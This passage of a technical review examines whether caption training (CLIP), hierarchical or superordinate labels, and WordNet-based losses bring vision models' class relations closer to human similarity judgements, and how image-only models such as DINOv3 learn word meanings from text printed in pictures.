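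These accuracies don't measure how either model relates its classes, since CLIP could distinguish the cars whether they formed a tight group or a loose one.

In the researchers' examples, CLIP groups pictures by kind of object and DINO groups them by appearance. These examples come from pairs of pictures with a similarity above 0.8 in one model and below 0.5 in the other. CLIP also matched some pictures by the text written in them. Ten million pictures form about 50 trillion pairs, so even if only one pair in a billion met the conditions, there would be 50,000 to choose from. The examples show that the models can disagree in these ways, but not how often they do.

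The researchers also measured the average similarity between pictures of different letters and digits. It was 0.877 for DINO and 0.713 for CLIP, so CLIP distinguished the symbols more clearly. For pictures of grids, dots and other patterns, DINO's average was slightly lower than CLIP's, at 0.478 against 0.497. Distinguishing letters is useful for reading but has little to do with whether a model places a husky near a wolf.

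None of these tests produced a class similarity matrix. They show that captions change which pictures are close together, but not whether captions bring the relations between classes closer to WordNet or to human judgement. Comparing class centroids from the two models, with an untrained transformer as the baseline, would test this directly.

In one variation, the researchers replaced CLIP's untrained text encoder with Vicuna, a language model already trained on text, which presumably related "husky" to "wolf" from the start. If captions helped the image encoder mainly through relations between words, this change should have improved it. But when they used the encoders to answer questions about pictures, average accuracy fell slightly, from 41.4 to 40.5 percent. The captions may therefore help mainly by connecting pictures with one another, as the argument about shared captions would suggest,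 though question answering tests this only indirectly.

### Predicting what people choose

*Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2023) compared how well models predict people's choices as they learn a new rule. In one task, 91 people saw 120 THINGS pictures one at a time and gave each to one of two cartoon dinosaurs with different tastes. The correct answer depended on a single feature, such as how metallic or how animal-like the object was. These features came from a 49-dimensional description of the objects that an earlier team had fitted to odd-one-out judgements. In a second task, 82 people chose between two pictures to earn points.

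For each of 86 networks, Demircan and colleagues fitted a simple linear model to the embeddings of the pictures that a person had already seen. They used its answer for the next picture to predict that person's choice, and scored the predictions with

R² = 1 − L_model / L_random

Here L is the negative log-likelihood of the choices, so 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect prediction. CLIP models took the first seven places in the dinosaur task and the first six in the other. They had also trained on the most pictures, between 400 million and 2 billion, and models trained on more pictures generally predicted people's choices better.

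To control for this, the researchers used networks that another team had trained on the same 15 million captioned pictures with CLIP's loss, SimCLR's loss, or both. At every model size, CLIP predicted people's choices better than SimCLR did, and the combination predicted them best. The captions therefore helped even when the pictures and the network design were the same.

Yet SimCLR came out ahead on two measurements that are closer to class relations. One was class separation,

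1 − (average distance within classes) / (average distance between all pictures)

which is higher when the pictures of each class form a tight group. The other compared each network's similarities with those in the 49-dimensional description of the objects. It used linear CKA, which is roughly the cosine between two similarity tables after centring them. Since the description came from human judgements, SimCLR's overall pattern of similarities was closer to the human one than CLIP's was, although CLIP predicted people's choices better.

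This surprised Demircan and colleagues, because both properties were associated with better predictions across all the vision models. The two results can both hold, because a linear model can give extra weight to the few features a rule depends on, while CKA uses the embedding as it is. Captions may therefore have the same effect here as in SigLIP, which outperformed DINOv2 on the Levels triplets with three classes only after a linear transformation.

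Even in this comparison, the two methods differ in more than language. Demircan and colleagues point out that a picture with its caption may contain more information than two altered copies of the picture. The methods also treat colour differently.

### Descriptions or labels for the same pictures

*Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2026) compares training on language with training on labels. Its networks had the same design, training pictures and random starting weights, but some learned to predict categories and others learned to predict a language model's embeddings. The networks trained to predict embeddings matched people's similarity judgements of scenes better.

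Embeddings come from language, but they also differ from one-hot labels by giving similar targets to similar descriptions. Training on them therefore penalises a network less for confusing similar descriptions than dissimilar ones. To find out whether the words themselves matter, one could train a third network on targets that have similar relations but come from another source, such as human ratings.

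A third approach is to train the same network to produce captions. In *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, Kibria and Lafond (2026) started with a vision transformer already trained on ImageNet's labels. They trained one copy to name the species in the CUB bird photos and another to provide the input from which the language model GPT-2 wrote captions. Both copies then received the same further training in naming species. Their final accuracies were close, at 85.7 percent for the copy trained only on labels and 84.7 percent for the copy also trained on captions.

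The researchers compared the models using saliency maps, which estimate how much each region of an image contributes to a model's answer. By one method, the share of saliency on the background was 69 percent after training on labels alone and 61 percent when training began with captions. By another, the shares were 61 and 56 percent. Saliency was also slightly more concentrated on parts such as the beak and wings in the model that began with captions.

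The bird captions described colours and parts but not the species or the background, so they may have directed the model towards the bird. In a second experiment, with photos of cats and dogs, the captions also described the surroundings. The background's share still fell, from 53 to 48 percent by the first method, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on leaving the background out of the captions.

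The study gives a reason to look for an effect of captions on class relations, but none of these measures compares one species with another, so it doesn't measure that effect. A model that relies less on the background might place two seabirds that both appear over water further apart, or it might keep them just as close because of their shape.

### Changing the labels instead

A model can learn people's ideas about which things belong together from captions, but researchers can also build these relations into the labels without using any sentences.

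*Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels* (Peterson, Soulos and colleagues, 2018) compared two Inception-v3 networks. One was a ready-made version trained on ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes. The other was trained with those classes grouped under 308 everyday names, so that every breed of dog was labeled "dog". People had rated the similarity of all 7,140 pairs among 120 pictures. The similarities from the 1,000-label network explained 38 percent of the variation in these ratings, and those from the 308-label network explained 57 percent.

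The order of training mattered. The 1,000-label network also reached 57 percent after its last block was retrained on the broader labels, but a network trained on the broader labels first and then the specific ones reached only 41 percent.

The network trained on the 308 broader labels also learned relations that the labels didn't contain. Its dendrogram divided the pictures into dogs, other natural things and artificial things, although no label marked anything as natural or artificial. The dendrogram for the 1,000-label network showed no clear hierarchy. This contrast may depend partly on the method of analysis, since Alsallakh and colleagues found clear groups of natural things and artifacts in the mistakes of networks trained on the 1,000 labels.

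The size of the improvement is uncertain for two reasons. Peterson and colleagues note that a different network, trained only on the 1,000 labels, had explained about as much of the variation in an earlier study, so broader labels are not necessary for that level of agreement. The ready-made network may also have differed in more than its labels, because the standard recipe for Inception-v3 includes label smoothing, which was associated with lower agreement in tests by Muttenthaler and colleagues.

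Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan (2021), in *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations*, used even broader labels. They trained small convolutional networks on 30 ImageNet classes, such as banana and van, which fell into ten superclasses, such as fruit and vehicle. One network learned only the 30 classes, one only the ten superclasses, and two learned both in different orders. The researchers then compared the networks' odd-one-out choices with 9,697 choices by 51 people:

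| Where the three objects come from | Class labels only | Superclass labels only | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One superclass (lemon, orange, banana) | 56% | 59% | – |
| Two superclasses (lemon, orange, minivan) | 87% | About 90% | 92% |
| Three superclasses (orangutan, minivan, lemon) | 59% | 63% | 80% |

The result for two superclasses is unsurprising, because the training labels already group the lemon with the orange. With three superclasses, the labels don't group any pair together, so the network could only learn how the classes relate from the pictures. Its 4-point lead suggests that broad labels can also improve relations they don't specify. The 3-point difference within a single superclass wasn't statistically significant, but the network did no worse there even though it had never needed to distinguish a lemon from an orange.

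The networks trained on both kinds of label did about as well as the superclass-only network. On brain recordings, however, the superclass-only network did worst of the four. Its similarities had an average correlation of 0.42 with those in three people's visual cortex, compared with 0.50 for the class-only network and 0.54 for the one that learned superclasses first and then classes. The only significant differences were between the highest- and lowest-scoring networks. Training on broad labels alone therefore doesn't improve every kind of match with people.

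Part of the benefit of superclasses seems to come from learning a few broad labels before many specific ones, whether or not the broad labels make sense. As a control, Ahn and colleagues made up meaningless superclasses, one of which contained flutes, lemons and lions, and trained a network on them before the 30 real classes. This network sometimes did about as well as the one that had started with real superclasses, both in recognising distorted pictures and in matching the brain recordings. The reported comparison didn't include the odd-one-out choices, for which sensible superclasses might matter more.

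Language can also influence which classes a dataset includes. *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning yields better models of human vision* (2021) introduced ecoset, a set of 1.5 million pictures in 565 everyday categories chosen using word frequencies and concreteness ratings. Networks trained on ecoset were better models of human behaviour and of higher visual areas of the brain. The pictures changed along with the categories, so the result doesn't separate their effects.

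### Teaching WordNet directly

Marjieh, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Human-Aligned Representations with Contrastive Learning and Generative Similarity*, went further and used the whole WordNet tree in training. They imagine walking down the tree from the top and choosing a branch at random at each fork. If two classes share the first K branches, and p₁ to p_K are the probabilities of choosing those branches, their similarity is

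s = (1/K) [1/p₁ + 1/(p₁p₂) + … + 1/(p₁p₂…p_K)]

Suppose every fork has two branches, so that each p is 1/2. If a husky and a wolf share three branches, s is (2 + 4 + 8)/3 = 4.67. If a husky and a goldfish share only the first branch, s is 2. The similarity rises with each shared branch, and it rises faster when the branch is unlikely, because sharing it is then more informative about the two classes. Training makes the cosine similarity of two pictures follow the logarithm of s.

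The researchers trained three versions of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. One used a loss based on WordNet similarities, one used SimCLR's loss, and one learned only whether two pictures belonged to the same class. They then trained simple classifiers on the embeddings to predict WordNet categories at every level of the tree. The network trained on WordNet similarities did best overall, as expected from its training.

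The network's match with human judgement is more informative. On the Levels triplets, it gave the highest probability to people's choices in all three conditions, including triplets in which every picture came from the same class. Relations from WordNet can bring a vision model's judgements closer to people's, even if the model never receives a sentence. But WordNet records how people use words, so the experiment removes captions but not language. It also doesn't compare this network with CLIP or an ordinary cross-entropy classifier, so we can't tell how much of the gap between those models the WordNet loss would close.

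Adding a hierarchy to the training can make a model less accurate. Stevens's review, *Hierarchy in Vision Models* (2024), describes experiments by Bertinetto and colleagues in which hierarchical training made mistakes milder but more frequent. Stevens suspects that this trade-off is hard to avoid, but the review includes a counterexample in which a hierarchical contrastive method reached 79.1 percent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 77.6 percent for ordinary cross-entropy.

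### How free of language is image-only training?

The image-only models that are compared with CLIP had no captions, but language may have influenced which pictures they trained on. The comparisons assume that these models learned without language.

Much of DINOv2's training data, for example, came from searching a large pool of web pictures for ones similar to those in labelled datasets, including ImageNet. The model never received the labels, but if a labelled dataset contains many photos of dogs, the search will find more dogs, and more of the model's training will involve differences between them. This could contribute to DINOv2's good match with WordNet on ImageNet classes. DINO's large gain on birds when it learned from ImageNet suggests that the choice of training images can have a strong effect.

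Web-SSL, a family of models by Fan and colleagues (2025), is trained on pictures from collections of web images with text, but the text is discarded. The pictures aren't selected for their likeness to labelled datasets. However, like the pictures used to train the DINO model on DataComp, they all come from collections that include only pictures someone published with words. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* reports that Fan and colleagues found image-only encoders can match encoders trained with captions at answering questions about pictures if the training is large enough. This suggests captions are less essential for that task, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of encoder relate classes in the same way.

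Pictures can also contain written language, on signs, packaging and screenshots. To find out whether image-only models learn from it, *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* tested whether they place written words with related meanings close together. The researchers printed 1,481 words and names, along with 80 made-up words, on the same 96 background photos. For each picture, they made a control with the lettering scrambled into a texture. They subtracted the control's embedding from the word's, averaged the differences over the 96 backgrounds, and then subtracted the average for the whole vocabulary. The resulting vector mostly reflects the word rather than the background or lettering style.

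They then looked at each vector's ten nearest neighbours. For a country, they checked whether its capital was among them, and for a word with a synonym, whether the synonym was. For 384 nouns in six categories, such as animals, food and plants, they measured what share of each noun's ten nearest neighbours among the other nouns belonged to the same category.

| Model | Capital among the ten nearest | Synonym among the ten nearest | Noun neighbours in the same category |
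|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, largest | 60% | 10% | 31% |
| DINOv3, second largest | 60% | 6% | 27% |
| CLIP, base size | 55% | 20% | 30% |
| DINOv2, largest | 0% | 1% | 18% |
| Web-SSL, one billion parameters | 0% | 1% | 19% |
| Untrained transformer | 2% | 1% | 18% |
| Text encoder (Qwen3, largest) | 97% | 74% | 71% |

The two largest DINOv3 models related countries to their capitals about as well as CLIP did, without training on captions. Spelling can't explain this, because "germany" and "berlin" are spelled very differently, and the researchers also balanced the noun categories for similar spelling. DINOv2 and the Web-SSL model did no better than the untrained transformer, although both have at least a billion parameters.

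A country and its capital are thematically related because they appear together on maps, posters and travel photos. The effect was smaller for the noun categories, which are taxonomic. In the largest DINOv3 model, about three of a noun's ten neighbours belonged to its category, compared with about two in the untrained transformer and seven in the text encoder. The researchers say their results don't establish a taxonomic hierarchy.

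They also don't show where these relations come from. DINOv3's training images come mainly from public Instagram posts and often contain writing. The model could learn to associate a word with whatever appears around it, including other words. If a poster shows both "Germany" and "Berlin", one crop may contain the first word and another the second. Training would then make the representations of the two crops more similar, as it could for a husky and a sled.

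DINOv3 links printed words to the things they name, and this may also affect how it relates photographs. In the second-largest version, most printed class names were closer to photos of their own class than to photos of any of the other 999 classes. The link was almost as strong when the researchers used only photos without detectable writing, so it doesn't depend on reading names in the test photos. But it could have formed in either direction. The model may have placed the word "tiger" based on photos of tigers, in which case the relations between animal words would largely copy those between animal photos. Or words that appear together may have drawn photos of different animals closer to one another, in which case part of DINOv3's class relations would come from language. To find out, researchers could train the same model again without pictures that contain writing and compare the two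 class similarity matrices.
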